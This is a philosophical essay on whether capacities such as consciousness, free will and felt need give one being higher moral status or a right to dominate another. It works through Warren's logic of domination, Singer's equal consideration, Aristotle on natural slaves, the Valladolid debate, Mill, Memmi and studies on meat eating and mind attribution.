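# Does consciousness, free will or felt need put one being above another?

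## What does it mean to rank one being above another?

A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have reasons, for that being's sake, to treat it in certain ways. Philosophers disagree about which beings have moral status, what gives it to them, and whether some have more of it than others. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) recounts that defenders of slavery usually pointed to some supposed natural difference between types of people and used it to attribute a lesser status to one of them. In the best-known version, Aristotle argued that some humans lacked the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight, and so needed masters who had it. We can call this kind of reasoning the argument from difference. It moves from "they differ from us" to "they are lesser", and then to "we may dominate them". Consciousness, free will and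 the capacity to feel one's own needs are all differences that might be used in such an argument.

The word "above" hides several claims. Take a woman of forty, a newborn baby and a pig. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* labels commonsense, the woman and the baby share the highest moral status, and most animals, presumably pigs among them, have less. Someone who places one of these beings above another might mean that:

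- others should treat the two differently;
- like interests count for more in one than in the other;
- one has a fuller moral status than the other;
- one may rule the other.

It is easy to slide down this list without noticing. But each claim can be true while the next one is false.

Different treatment is the easiest to accept. The woman can vote, sign a lease and refuse an operation. Somebody has to decide for the baby, and the pig has no use for a ballot or a school. *Moral Status*, a chapter from a book on bioethics, makes the same point by comparing humans with cats. Managing an adult human's life for her own good is usually a problem, while managing a cat's usually isn't, and humans need a formal education that cats don't. These differences are compatible with equal consideration, the principle of giving like interests the same weight, whoever has them. The baby is a clearer example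 than the cat, because adults override a baby's wishes all day long and hardly anyone concludes that its pain counts for less.

Suppose now that the woman and the pig are in equally bad pain for the same length of time. If her interests count for more than the pig's equal interests, others have a stronger reason to relieve her pain, although she has no more at stake than the pig. In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan imagines a very simple creature whose suffering has a badness of 100 and a person whose suffering has a badness of 90. If the person's moral status doubles the strength of the reason to help, that reason has a strength of 180, and the person comes first even though the creature suffers more.

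But one being's interest can count for more than another's similar interest without any difference in status. A father has a special reason to feed his own hungry baby before a stranger's equally hungry baby, though the two babies have the same moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the reasons that make up moral status, which every moral agent has, including any intelligent Martian, from reasons that come from relationships, contracts and joint commitments. So extra weight indicates a higher status only if it comes from what the being is like, rather than from whose child it is.

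A being could also have a fuller moral status even though its pain counts no more than anyone else's. McMahan observes that many people hold roughly this view. They think killing a fetus or an animal is less serious than killing a person, because the victim has a lower status, but that the reason against causing suffering is equally strong whoever the victim is. In *Response* (1991), a short reply to a critic, DeGrazia defended a formal version of the view, on which the principle of equal consideration does not entail equal moral status. He located the differences in status mainly in the value of a being's life, and to a lesser extent in its freedom. Rossi (2010), in *Is Equal Moral Consideration Really Compatible with Unequal Moral Status?*, questioned whether the two ideas are compatible. *Moral Status* more or less rules out the combination, since it treats a difference in status as unequal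 weight for comparable interests. Some of this disagreement is about words. The wider usage of "status" seems more helpful because it leaves open whether a being might have extra protection against being killed but not against pain.

The woman's higher status does not give her authority over the pig. Her status consists of reasons for other people to treat her in certain ways, and a strong claim not to be killed does not entitle her to give orders. In the British peerage, an earl outranks a viscount but has no right to run the viscount's household. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, defends the view that people have a higher moral status than animals, but he also calls the way humans treat animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". Authority can also exist where status is equal. Parents may overrule a seven-year-old for her own good, although she has the same full moral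 status as they do. An argument from higher status to a right to rule therefore needs a further premise.

### The basic terms

*Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how to treat it, and those obligations rest on its interests. A vandal who wrecks a car wrongs the owner but not the car, which has no interests and so can't be owed anything. Someone who beats a dog for fun wrongs the dog, at least if dogs have moral status.

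A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for what it does. The woman is both. The baby and the pig, assuming both have moral status, are only patients. Under these definitions, a patient doesn't have to be able to return the consideration it receives.

A being is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. Sentience is narrower, being the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A creature that saw colours and heard sounds but was indifferent to all of it would be conscious without being sentient.

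McMahan describes "unconnected individuals", beings that feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires, intentions, hopes or fears, and so no psychological link to their own past or future. He suspects that some simple animals are like this, though his argument requires only that such beings are possible.

Free will is the control over one's choices that moral responsibility is thought to require. Some philosophers ask only that a being can weigh reasons and act on them, while others insist that more than one course of action must really be open to it. Kant's notion of autonomy, the capacity to set ends through practical reasoning, is closely related. Pigs and newborns feel a good deal but probably lack free will on most of these accounts. It is open to dispute whether a being could have free will without feeling, but if so, an example would be an imaginary reasoner that governed its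 conduct by argument and never enjoyed or minded anything.

A felt need is a lack that harms a being and that the being experiences as a lack. A hungry newborn has a felt need but no free will. A thirsty plant has no felt need, assuming that plants feel nothing. *Moral Status* compares the "needs" of plants to a car's need for petrol, since both require something to function but neither has a point of view from which the shortage matters. McMahan's unconnected individuals can be in pain, but if feeling a need involves wanting something, they never feel one.

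Domination is a relation in which one being has the power to interfere in another's life at will, without having to answer to the other. It doesn't require a superior mind, since a dull slaveholder can dominate a brilliant slave. It doesn't require cruelty either. A farmer who treats a pig kindly still dominates it if only his own inclination keeps him kind.

### What full moral status contains

Full moral status is the highest degree of moral status. People usually attribute it to ordinary adult humans, and everyone who has it has it equally. The concept is mostly non-utilitarian. Utilitarians judge an act by the total welfare it produces, so for them a being counts when its interests are included in the calculation. Non-utilitarians think that a being with moral status also gives others reasons that can conflict with the best overall result, and that ignoring those reasons wrongs the being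 itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the core of full moral status as a stringent presumption against interference. Others may not kill the being, experiment on it or directly make it suffer, and in most circumstances they may not do so even to save several beings of the same status. Some considerations, such as a killer's enjoyment of the killing, carry no weight at all against the presumption. Very large stakes, such as the lives of a great many people, may override it, but even then there is something to regret. The presumption is also much stronger than whatever reason there is against killing, say, a rabbit in a medical experiment.

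Some philosophers add that there is a strong reason to aid beings with full moral status, though it is more easily overridden than the ban on killing. If a rescuer can spare only one of two beings the same harm, the one with full moral status has the stronger claim, other things being equal. Fewer philosophers explicitly add a strong reason to treat such beings fairly. If several people could benefit equally from some good and none has a special claim to it, whoever distributes it has a strong reason to share it equally or in some other fair way. In the encyclopedia's example, a farmer feeding cows and chickens need not worry about fairness between them.

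Equality among those with full moral status is demanding. McMahan calls one part of it the equal wrongness of killing, meaning that when killing is wrong, the victim's age, intelligence and temperament do not change how wrong it is. This holds even though a twenty-year-old loses far more by dying than a ninety-year-old does.

Lesser degrees of status are much vaguer. They might involve the same kinds of reasons, only weaker, so that there is a strong reason not to kill a dog and a very weak one not to kill a fish. Or they might involve fewer protections, so that it is wrong to hurt a chicken but not to kill it painlessly. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* also raises the possibility that "full" status is not the highest, and that some being could have a higher status than ordinary adult humans.

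### Admitting a being and raising it

A capacity can qualify a being for moral concern, or it can give a higher rank to a being that already qualifies. *Moral Status* treats sentience as a capacity of the first kind. Its argument starts with a case in which someone secretly beats a wild bird to death. The bird belongs to nobody, and nobody will ever find out, so the act damages no property and upsets no animal lover. The act is still wrong, and the chapter finds no adequate explanation except that the bird itself has moral status. Since a bird is not a person in any ordinary sense, a being doesn't have to be a person to qualify.

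The chapter then uses personhood for a different purpose, to determine how strong a being's rights are. It defines a person as a being with a narrative identity, meaning a fairly complex understanding of herself as lasting over time and having a life story. Persons have rights that forbid others to sacrifice them for the greater good. Sentient beings with some awareness of themselves over time have rights that are easier to override. Sentient beings without any self-awareness have no rights, though their pains still count as much as anyone's.

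Kagan uses "moral standing" for whether a being counts at all and "moral status" for how much it counts. For Kant, autonomy settled both questions. It gave a being its dignity, and others could treat a being without autonomy as a mere means. Kagan's distinction matters because people so often offer evidence that a being counts as evidence that it counts for more than others. The fact that a being must feel something to count does not show that a being with richer feelings counts for more.

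A capacity may also matter by degree or only past a threshold. Suppose the capacity to value things is what matters, where valuing something means judging it good or worth defending, not merely wanting it. On a threshold view, a being that could recognise only one value, and only rarely, would have the same status as one that recognised hundreds. On a scalar view, the being with more of the capacity would have the higher status.

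Both views have problems. A scalar view based on intelligence would give more intelligent people a stronger right not to be killed. Defenders of a threshold view have to explain why the line falls where it does. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes the standard objection that it seems arbitrary to grant status to one being and refuse it to another that has only slightly less of the same property.

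### More to lose, or a higher status?

Most people would save a woman from a fire before saving a pig. This is weaker evidence than it looks that she ranks higher, because she may simply have more to lose.

*Moral Status* applies this to the human and the cat. Death deprives each of whatever good its life still held, but the human loses projects, long relationships and a future to which she has many more psychological ties. Being confined to one house harms both, but it harms the human more because more of what she cares about lies outside. Even equally intense physical pain may harm them to different degrees. As McMahan points out, suffering distracts a person from everything else she might be doing, sometimes to the point of paralysis, and a creature without agency has less for the pain to interrupt. The interests differ in all of these cases, so a rescuer who gives like interests the same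 weight can save the human first and still believe that the two have the same moral status.

This weakens an argument DeGrazia made in 1991. He wrote that if a human and a trout had equal moral status, there would be no more reason to save the human than the trout in a lifeboat, and he could not believe that. But the human stands to lose far more than the trout, and that is enough to explain the choice. DeGrazia granted that interests could account for his judgement, though he thought the intuition about the value of the two lives was at least as solid as any theory.

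McMahan provides a better test, in which the being with the supposedly lower status loses more. He compares killing a cow that would otherwise live contentedly for another ten years with killing a person, without her consent, who would otherwise live less contentedly for one more week. The cow has the stronger interest in continuing to live. McMahan suspects that most people, philosophers included, still think it worse to kill the person, and he attributes the difference to her higher status.

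The example separates status from loss, but it relies on an intuition that the words "without her consent" may partly explain. A defender of equal status could reply that a person has an interest in having others respect her refusals, that a cow has no such interest, and that a short life expectancy does not weaken it. McMahan would instead count respect for her refusal as part of her status. The example also covers only killing, and McMahan finds it much less intuitive that a cow's physical suffering matters less than the same suffering in a person.

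## How does a difference become a right to dominate?

The American philosopher Karen Warren wrote out the argument from difference step by step, including the premises that people who rely on it tend to leave unspoken. Warren was an ecofeminist, someone who sees important connections between men's domination of women and human domination of nature. Warren (1990), in *The Power and the Promise of Ecological Feminism*, located the connection in a shared pattern of reasoning. She gave two versions of it, which come to this:

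| Step | A: humans over plants and rocks | B: men over women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans can consciously and radically change the community they live in. Plants and rocks can't. | Western culture identifies women with nature and the physical, and men with the "human" and the mental. |
| 2 | Anything with this capacity is morally superior to anything without it. | Anything identified with nature and the physical is inferior to anything identified with the "human" and the mental. |
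| 3 | So humans are morally superior to plants and rocks. | So women are inferior to men. |
| 4 | If X is morally superior to Y, X has a moral justification for subordinating Y. | If X is superior to Y, X has a justification for subordinating Y. |
| 5 | So humans have a moral justification for subordinating plants and rocks. | So men have a justification for subordinating women. |

Warren accepted neither conclusion but wanted to show what a person has to believe to reach them. She called the reasoning that depends on step 4 the "logic of domination". In an earlier article, *Critical Thinking and Feminism* (Warren, 1988), she described it as supplying "the missing assumption that superiority justifies subordination".

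Both arguments are logically valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion in step 5 has to reject step 1, 2 or 4.

### What the premises contribute

A1 by itself only describes a difference. Warren allows that we could even call this difference a kind of superiority, since humans are better than rocks at reforming their communities, just as a locksmith is better than a surgeon at opening doors. But being better at something isn't the same as being morally better, and it gives no one a right over anyone else. Warren also mentions that humans, plants and rocks all belong to an ecological community, and someone could argue for fellowship from that similarity instead.

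A2 and A4 make the evaluative claims. A2 turns a capacity into a rank, and A4 turns the rank into a permission. Either can look harmless, depending on what "morally superior" means. If it means "able to change one's community", A2 is true by definition, but A4 becomes the startling claim that anyone with this ability may subordinate anyone without it. If it means "entitled to rule", A4 is trivial, but A2 becomes the startling claim that having the capacity entitles one to rule. A speaker who uses the first meaning in A2 and the second in A4 will seem to have established a right to rule, but only because the phrase has changed its meaning.

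The two versions also differ in that A4 requires *moral* superiority, while B4 requires only superiority. Taken literally, B4 would let any kind of superiority justify subordination, including greater height.

Warren doesn't object to ranking as such. Biologists need hierarchies to classify plants, and people often rank things without hurting anyone. She thinks even ranking things by value might be acceptable outside oppressive settings, though she leaves open whether present-day Western societies contain any such settings. Her main objection is to A4, so someone could hold the hierarchy view, on which moral status comes in degrees, and still agree with her that higher status doesn't justify subordinating those with lower status.

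### Is and ought

David Hume made the general point behind this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality would make claims about what is the case, then suddenly switch to claims about what ought to be. Hume thought they owed the reader an explanation of how the new claims could follow from claims of an entirely different kind. Philosophers usually take the lesson to be that purely factual premises never entail a substantive moral conclusion.

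A1 is factual and A5 is moral, so the argument needs a step between them. In practice, people draw opposite conclusions from much the same fact. A toddler can't plan for next winter, and his parents treat this as a reason to look after him. Aristotle treated a supposed lack of foresight in some adults as a reason for them to have masters.

John Searle challenged Hume's gap in 1964. He argued that if Jones promises to pay Smith five dollars, Jones has placed himself under an obligation and so ought to pay. This seems to derive an "ought" from an "is". The usual reply is that the derivation works only for people who already accept the practice of promising, which includes accepting that promises bind. Military rank is similar. A sergeant outranks a private, so it seems that the private ought to obey, but this follows only because the army attached authority to the rank when it created it. Someone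 who believes that God gave humans dominion over nature can say that this rank also came with authority. Without such a grant, the authority still has to be argued for.

Hume's gap shows that A2 and A4 need their own defence, not that they are false. Arguments on behalf of animals need evaluative premises just as much. "Pigs suffer, so we shouldn't hurt them for fun" depends on the premise that suffering gives others a reason not to cause it. Almost everyone accepts that premise, so almost nobody states it. If A2 were equally hard to deny, leaving it unstated would do no harm.

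### Changing the capacity

Warren's A1 is about the power to reform a community, but other capacities, such as consciousness, fit just as well. A woman is conscious and a thistle presumably isn't, so if whatever is conscious is morally superior to whatever isn't, the woman is superior to the thistle, and by A4 she may subordinate it. A pig may subordinate the thistle too, since pigs are also conscious, but this version gives the woman no authority over the pig. To give her that authority, its defender would have to switch to something like richer consciousness, which is a different A1 and needs a different A2.

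Free will places the woman above the pig, if pigs don't have it. It also places her above her newborn baby. Adding A4 would justify her in subordinating the baby simply because she is superior to it, not because the baby needs someone to make decisions for it.

Ranking by felt need gives a different order again. The woman and the hungry pig both feel their needs, and a thirsty plant doesn't. An imaginary reasoner that governed itself by argument and never minded anything would therefore rank below the pig. But someone could just as easily reverse A2 here. Theologians have often counted lacking nothing among God's perfections, and on that view needing things is a mark of a lower being. The two sides can agree on every fact about who needs what and still rank the beings differently.

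An argument of exactly the same form can be made from running speed. A cheetah can run about twice as fast as the fastest human sprinter. If whatever runs faster is morally superior to whatever runs slower, cheetahs are morally superior to us and, by A4, they are morally justified in subordinating us. Nobody believes this. The argument's A1 is easier to verify than the A1 of any of the others, but it differs from them in its A2, which no one has any reason to accept.

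So a defender of one of the other capacities has to explain why its version of A2 is better than the cheetah's. A defender of consciousness could start by pointing out that a being that experiences nothing has no point of view from which things could go well or badly. That is a reason to think a being must be conscious to count at all, but the defender would still need to explain why consciousness should raise one being above others that also count.

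### Being different and lacking something

People sometimes defend a ranking with the bare argument "They are unlike us", which names no capacity. The capacity argument is "They lack X", where X is reason, free will or something else. Warren's version A is a capacity argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Environmental Philosophy* describes this as the typical form of the logic of domination, in which those on top have some characteristic that those below lack.

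The bare argument has a problem that the capacity argument avoids. If the pigs are unlike us, we are equally unlike them. So if unlikeness made a being lesser, each side would be lesser than the other, and A4 would entitle each to subordinate the other. To avoid this, the speaker has to add that being like *us* makes a being superior. But a Martian could say the same about being like Martians, and would have as good a case for ruling humans as humans have for ruling pigs.

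A defender might reply that we're allowed to favour our own, as a father may feed his own child first. But that doesn't make strangers' children lesser beings or give the father any power over them.

Naming a capacity breaks the symmetry between the two parties, since one has it and the other doesn't. Critics can then ask whether the other party really lacks the capacity, and whether lacking it matters. But the speaker still has to explain why they chose that capacity. Bats can find their way by echo and most people can't, yet humans don't usually treat echolocation as a reason to rank one being above another. If the speaker chose the capacity because their own group has it and the other doesn't, the argument still rests on the bare fact that the two groups differ.

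Showing that the lower-ranked party has a mind may not be enough to defeat the ranking. The ecofeminist Val Plumwood argued that mind-like qualities are widespread in nature, and used this to support an ethic that rejects moral hierarchy. Andrews (1998), in *Weak Panpsychism and Environmental Ethics*, objected that hierarchy is compatible with mind being widespread in nature. This seems right, because someone who learns that the lower party has a mind can still claim that it has less of one, and so keep the ranking with a new A1.

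### Singer's reply to the second premise

The classic reply to A2 is Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration, which he applied to animals in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer accepts that beings differ in many ways and that these differences often call for different treatment. But he denies that a similar interest counts for less because the being that has it is less capable. If two beings would suffer equally, their suffering counts equally, even if only one of them can do algebra.

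Two beings given the same slap may not have a like interest in avoiding it. Singer points out that a slap that would make a baby cry might hardly bother a horse. Slapping the baby is worse because it hurts more, and we don't need to suppose that babies rank higher. There must be some blow, perhaps with a heavy stick, that would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby. On Singer's principle, hitting the horse that hard for no good reason is as wrong as slapping the baby for no good reason.

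Singer's main argument for the principle starts with human equality. People differ in intelligence, strength and kindness. If equality were a factual claim about these traits, it would be false, and any new finding of an average difference between two groups would put their equality in doubt. Singer concludes that equality is instead a moral principle about how much weight to give people's interests. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who himself owned slaves, as saying that Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's persons or property. Singer asks why having less understanding should reduce the weight of a pig's interests if it doesn't reduce the weight of a human's.

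A defender of the hierarchy view could answer that the principle of equal consideration only contradicts A2, at least where A2 gives the superior party's interests more weight, and that contradicting a premise doesn't show it to be false. This is a fair reply to the principle alone, but it doesn't answer the argument from human equality. The defender still has to explain why differences in capacity matter so much between species and so little between people.

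Equal consideration also doesn't remove one being's power over another. A farmer might give his pigs' interests the same weight as his own and still dominate them, because his power over them is unchecked. The principle takes away one justification for that power, but it doesn't by itself require him to give it up.

### The dispute over Warren's argument

Warren argued that feminists must also oppose the domination of nature. All feminists reject B5, the conclusion that men may subordinate women, so they must reject B4. Since B4 and A4 are nearly the same premise, they must also reject A4, and with it the justification for subordinating plants and rocks. Warren thought this held whether or not B1 and B2 are true. She reports that most feminists think the Western tradition assumed B1, and that many ecofeminists think it assumed B2. Ecofeminists reject B2, and many also reject B1 as an account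 of what women are really like.

Feldman (1998), in *Some Problems With Ecofeminism*, denied that feminists have to follow Warren here. Someone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must reject at least one premise, but she can choose which. Feldman describes a feminist in the Enlightenment tradition, who believes that all persons are entitled to govern themselves because they are rational. She can dismiss B1 as a false belief about women, or B2 as an illegitimate leap. Since she then regards men and women as moral equals, B4 does not apply to them, and she can still accept A4 for rocks.

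Feldman is right as a point of logic. One might still worry about a feminist who keeps B4, since she believes that one group of people *would* be entitled to rule another if it were superior. Feldman answers that the Enlightenment view separates moral equality from equality in fact. She notes that Mary Wollstonecraft and John Stuart Mill both claimed moral equality for women while leaving some doubt about whether women match men in every ability. Mill thought nobody could know, because nobody had ever observed women free of men's domination. Separating the two kinds of equality protects women well enough, but it does nothing for beings that aren't persons.

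Feldman goes further and argues that domination can be unjust *as domination* only if the dominated party has a will. On this view, a man who controls a woman wrongs her by bending or ignoring her will for his own purposes, and so treating an agent as a thing. An eagle may dominate a mountaintop, but it would make no sense to call this an injustice to the mountain, which has no will. Feldman accepts that logging an old forest may still be wrong because it destroys a rare, working ecosystem. But she thinks this is a different kind of wrong from the subordination of women, and that Warren was mistaken to treat the two as the same.

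This is persuasive about rocks, but what it implies for a pig is much less clear. Feldman observes in a note that many animals are conscious and have wills, although people don't regard them as agents capable of making choices, and she explicitly leaves open whether human domination of them is unjust. But she uses more than one standard. At one point the dominated party needs only "some kind of will", while elsewhere what matters is a rational or moral will, the source of a person's dignity. A pig shoving at a gate has some kind of will, and the farmer who bolts the gate overrides it. If that is enough, the domination of pigs can be unjust for the same sort of reason as the domination of women, and Warren regains much of what she wanted. If the will must be rational or moral, Feldman has made something close to free will the condition for suffering this kind of injustice. She would need to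 argue for that, especially as it would seem to exclude newborn babies.

Many ecofeminists draw a line similar to Feldman's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that only beings with features such as rationality, cognitive capacity or sentience can be oppressed. Many of them think this includes animals, especially domesticated ones, but not rocks and rivers. They still think that human domination of rocks and rivers can be unjust, which Feldman would dispute.

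Other critics objected to A4 itself. Green (1994), in *Freud, wollstonecraft, and ecofeminism*, argued that the links between women's emancipation and environmental goals are practical rather than conceptual. She also objected that Warren's principle can be read in two ways, neither of them acceptable. The word "subordinating" is in any case ambiguous. It could mean giving Y's interests less weight than X's similar interests. Defenders of the hierarchy view accept something like this, but it is much weaker than a right to rule. It could also mean ruling Y, in which case A4 does support domination but is far less plausible.

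Andrews objected that A4 can't distinguish oppressive domination from harmless domination. One test case is a parent who puts a protesting four-year-old to bed. The parent is superior in knowledge and foresight and overrides the child, but this isn't oppressive.

Amy Goff-Yates defended Warren against both critics in 2000, arguing that the logic of domination does reveal something important about the concept of oppression. One way to handle the bedtime case is to look at what justifies the parent's power, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. On its account, responsible parents may have power and privilege over their children without oppressing them, and the relationship becomes oppressive only when the logic of domination is added. The parent sends the child to bed because the child needs sleep. A parent who claimed instead that adults are superior beings and may therefore do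 as they please with children would be relying on A4, and most of us would find that claim worrying for the child's sake.

This reply works, but it makes A4 a feature of how people justify their power, not of the power itself. A slaveholder who never tried to justify himself would still dominate his slaves. Some justifications also don't depend on a ranking. *Subordinate and oppressive conceptual frameworks*, another defence of ecofeminism, traces the suffering of women, animals and other oppressed groups to a single mindset that sorts beings into superior and inferior. Feldman's example of Rousseau counts against such a uniform explanation. Rousseau wanted women trained for submission to uphold the order of the family. Someone could give that reason while believing that women were men's equals in every capacity, and rejecting B4 would not answer it.

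## Does the low ranking come before the domination or after it?

People who rule others may have reversed the argument from difference, taking power first and deciding afterwards that those they rule lack some capacity. The order does not affect whether the argument is sound, but it matters for how far we should trust the claim that the capacity is missing, since those who make that claim often benefit from it.

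### Aristotle's natural slaves

Aristotle argued in *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. He was answering people who held that only law separates the slave from the free man, and that a master's rule is unjust because it interferes with nature. Aristotle said that natural slaves lack the power to deliberate, while a free woman has it "without authority" and a child has it in an immature form. He concluded that all of them need a free man to rule them, though he should rule each in a different way.

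Scholars disagree about what Aristotle meant by "without authority." He may have meant that a woman's reason fails to control her feelings, which would be a claim about her mind. Or he may have meant that her decisions carried no authority with men. The second claim was largely true in Athens, but only because Athenian men had arranged things that way, so on this reading the supposed deficiency is the domination itself.

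Aristotle's account of the natural slave has a different problem, because a slave has to be useful. He must understand what his master wants, so Aristotle allowed that he can follow reason although he doesn't possess it. Other animals can't even follow it and act on instinct. Aristotle saw that if slaves can be brave and self-controlled, it is unclear how they differ from free men. But it seems absurd to say they can't, since they are human and share in reason. He concluded that a slave has as much virtue as his work requires. He also criticised people who thought masters should only give slaves orders and not reason with them, because slaves need admonition even more than children do. But there is little point in admonishing someone who can't weigh what he hears. Aristotle adds that masters who can afford it leave their households to stewards and spend their time on philosophy or politics.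 Greek stewards were often slaves, and running a household for an absent master takes much deliberation.

A defender of Aristotle could point out that carrying out a plan is easier than making one, as an apprentice can follow a recipe he could never have invented. But this difference is one of degree and exists among free men too, whereas Aristotle insisted that natural rulers and natural subjects differ in kind.

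Aristotle also had no reliable way of telling who the natural slaves were. He thought nature intends to give slaves strong bodies and free men upright ones, but he admitted that the opposite often happens and that nobody can see the beauty of a soul. Capture in war was no guide either, since enemies might capture and sell a man of the highest rank. He says Greeks avoided calling such men slaves by using the word only for foreigners. Taken strictly, his theory condemns some of the slavery around him, because he thought that a master and a slave held only by law and force have no common interest. But a master who accepted the theory couldn't tell whether his own slave was a natural one.

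Elsewhere Aristotle gives a simpler reason for having slaves, which is that shuttles can't weave by themselves. That reason holds whatever slaves' minds are like. The Greeks had also kept slaves for centuries before he wrote. Aristotle, who owned slaves himself, may have sincerely believed that they couldn't deliberate, but nobody had founded the institution he was defending on that belief.

### The dispute at Valladolid

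In 1550 Charles V, who ruled Spain and its empire, called a group of theologians and jurists to Valladolid to consider whether wars of conquest in the Americas were just. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar who had translated Aristotle's *Politics* into Latin, defended the wars as just, and Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop of Chiapas, argued against them. The two men addressed the judges separately, and the hearings continued into 1551.

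Sepúlveda had never crossed the Atlantic. In a dialogue some years earlier, he had claimed that the peoples of the Americas were as inferior to Spaniards as children are to adults. He considered them natural slaves in Aristotle's sense. He thought they would benefit from the rule of wiser people, and that Spaniards could rightly subdue them by force if they refused it. He also argued that war would end idolatry and human sacrifice, save the people who would otherwise have been sacrificed, and make it easier for missionaries to preach.

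Las Casas had lived in the Americas for many years and had once profited from the forced labour of Indians. He replied that "barbarian" can mean someone who is cruel, has no writing or isn't Christian, and that none of these shows an inability to reason. Barbarians in the strict sense, who cannot govern themselves, are rare accidents of nature, he argued, and God's creation would be badly flawed if they filled a continent. He also pointed to the cities, laws and crafts of the Americas, which people unable to deliberate could hardly have produced. In his view, even human sacrifice didn't prove a lack of reason, because a reasoning person could make the terrible mistake of offering the gods the most valuable thing they had.

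Las Casas mostly denied that Aristotle's theory applied to these peoples, not that people without reason need masters. In Warren's version of the argument, this amounts to rejecting the factual premise and leaving the others largely unchallenged. The reply is powerful when the facts support it, but it protects only those judged to have reason. Earlier in his life, Las Casas had recommended bringing enslaved Africans to the Caribbean to spare the Indians, which he later bitterly regretted.

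The judges left no collective verdict. By the time they met, Spaniards had been exploiting Indian labour for about half a century, so Sepúlveda's theory can't have started it. He doesn't seem to have written to protect estates of his own, but the people who did have estates to protect appreciated his work, and the Spanish town council of Mexico City later voted to send him a gift.

### The subjection of women

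In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argued that if even a thinker as great as Aristotle could find slavery natural, Mill's contemporaries should be suspicious of how natural men's rule over women seemed to them. He doubted that any domination had ever seemed unnatural to those who held it. He also thought that men first controlled women because they were physically stronger, and that the law later turned this control into a right. In his view, nobody had compared the abilities of the two sexes and then decided who should rule.

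Mill claimed that nobody could know women's nature, partly because men's rule had shaped the evidence. He compared women to a tree grown half in a hothouse and half in the snow, whose owner might come to think it grows that way by nature. Similarly, a girl whose parents never let her study geometry will know none, and even an honest observer with nothing to gain may conclude that girls have no aptitude for it. So domination can tempt the ruler to see a deficiency that isn't there, and it can also produce the deficiency or the appearance of one.

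Mill accepted the objection that if nobody can know women's nature, nobody can know that women are men's equals in ability either. But he thought women's achievements prove what they can do, and that the lack of an achievement is only weak evidence that they are incapable of it. He added that nobody needs to forbid women to do what they are unable to do, because competition will keep them out of any profession they would be bad at. A ban therefore suggests that someone expects them to succeed, or at least isn't confident that they would fail.

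Part of this argument also applies to other animals. A sow in a narrow crate has little opportunity to explore, build a nest or choose her company, so her keeper learns little about her from seeing that she does none of these things. But biologists can also watch wild boar, whereas Mill thought nobody had ever seen women outside the rule of men.

### Memmi's definition of racism

Albert Memmi, a writer who grew up in Tunisia under French rule, went further than Mill and made the order of events part of his definition of racism. He defined it as giving a generalised and final value to real or imaginary differences, to the accuser's benefit and at the victim's expense, in order to justify the accuser's privileges or aggression. In Warren's terms, the accuser starts from the conclusion and then looks for premises. Memmi's examples came from the colonies, where the colonisers called the colonised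 lazy. They said this of an entire people, including those who visibly worked all day, and used it to justify paying them so little.

Memmi's definition usefully allows the differences to be real, since a critic who argues only that a difference doesn't exist may miss what is wrong with how the accuser uses it. But a definition can't establish that domination usually comes before the low ranking. Someone might sincerely come to believe that a group is inferior before having any power over it, and Memmi's definition wouldn't cover that person.

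The history of slavery is better evidence. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* observes that Aristotle did not tie natural slavery to race, and that the slaves of ancient Greece came from many countries. By the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Western slavery was largely confined to particular races, and its defenders often appealed to unsupported, quasi-scientific theories of racial difference. The deficiency that supposedly justified slavery had changed to match the people who were now enslaved. We would expect this if the ranking followed the domination, although once such theories existed, they also helped people justify enslaving more of the same groups.

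### Eating animals and judging their minds

Unlike historians, psychologists can give some people power over others, on a very small scale, and see whether their opinions of those others change. They first need a way to measure how much mind people attribute to others.

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner developed the best-known method in 2007. More than 2,000 people compared thirteen characters online, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a robot, a dead woman and God, on eighteen mental capacities. Two dimensions explained most of the variation in the answers. The researchers called them "experience", which covers capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and "agency", which covers self-control, planning and memory. Participants thought God had much agency and little experience, and the baby the reverse. Their wish to avoid harming a character correlated with its perceived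 experience (0.85, where 1 would be perfect), and their view that it would deserve punishment correlated with its perceived agency (0.82). This is close to the distinction between moral patients and moral agents. Other researchers have found one dimension or three, so the number probably depends on the characters and the questions.

Eating meat is a good test of whether people adjust these judgements to suit themselves, because many people like animals and dislike harming them but eat them anyway. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave people either dried beef or dried nuts and then asked them about a cow. Eating beef lowered people's sense of obligation to animals in general and the moral status they gave the cow. It only indirectly reduced the mental states they ascribed to the cow.

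*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) followed this up with three studies of Australian students. In the first, 71 students rated 32 animals on ten capacities from Gray, Gray and Wegner, and the researchers then left out the eight vegetarians. The more willing the students were to eat an animal, the less mind they attributed to it (a correlation of –0.42). They also thought it more wrong to eat animals they credited with more mind (0.80). But these correlations fit either order, since people may play down the minds of the animals they eat or avoid eating animals they think have minds.

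In the second study, sixty-six meat eaters saw one picture of a cow and one of a sheep, both standing in grass. They read that one animal would move to other paddocks and graze, and that the other would go to an abattoir and end up as meat in supermarkets. Participants attributed slightly less mind to the animal bound for the abattoir.

In the third study, students first rated a cow or a sheep. Later they learned they would be tasting either roast meat or apples. With the food on the table in front of them, both groups wrote an essay about how meat gets to the shops, and then rated the other animal. The students expecting apples hardly changed their ratings, while those expecting meat lowered theirs. Eight of the original 128 had dropped out because they didn't want to eat meat.

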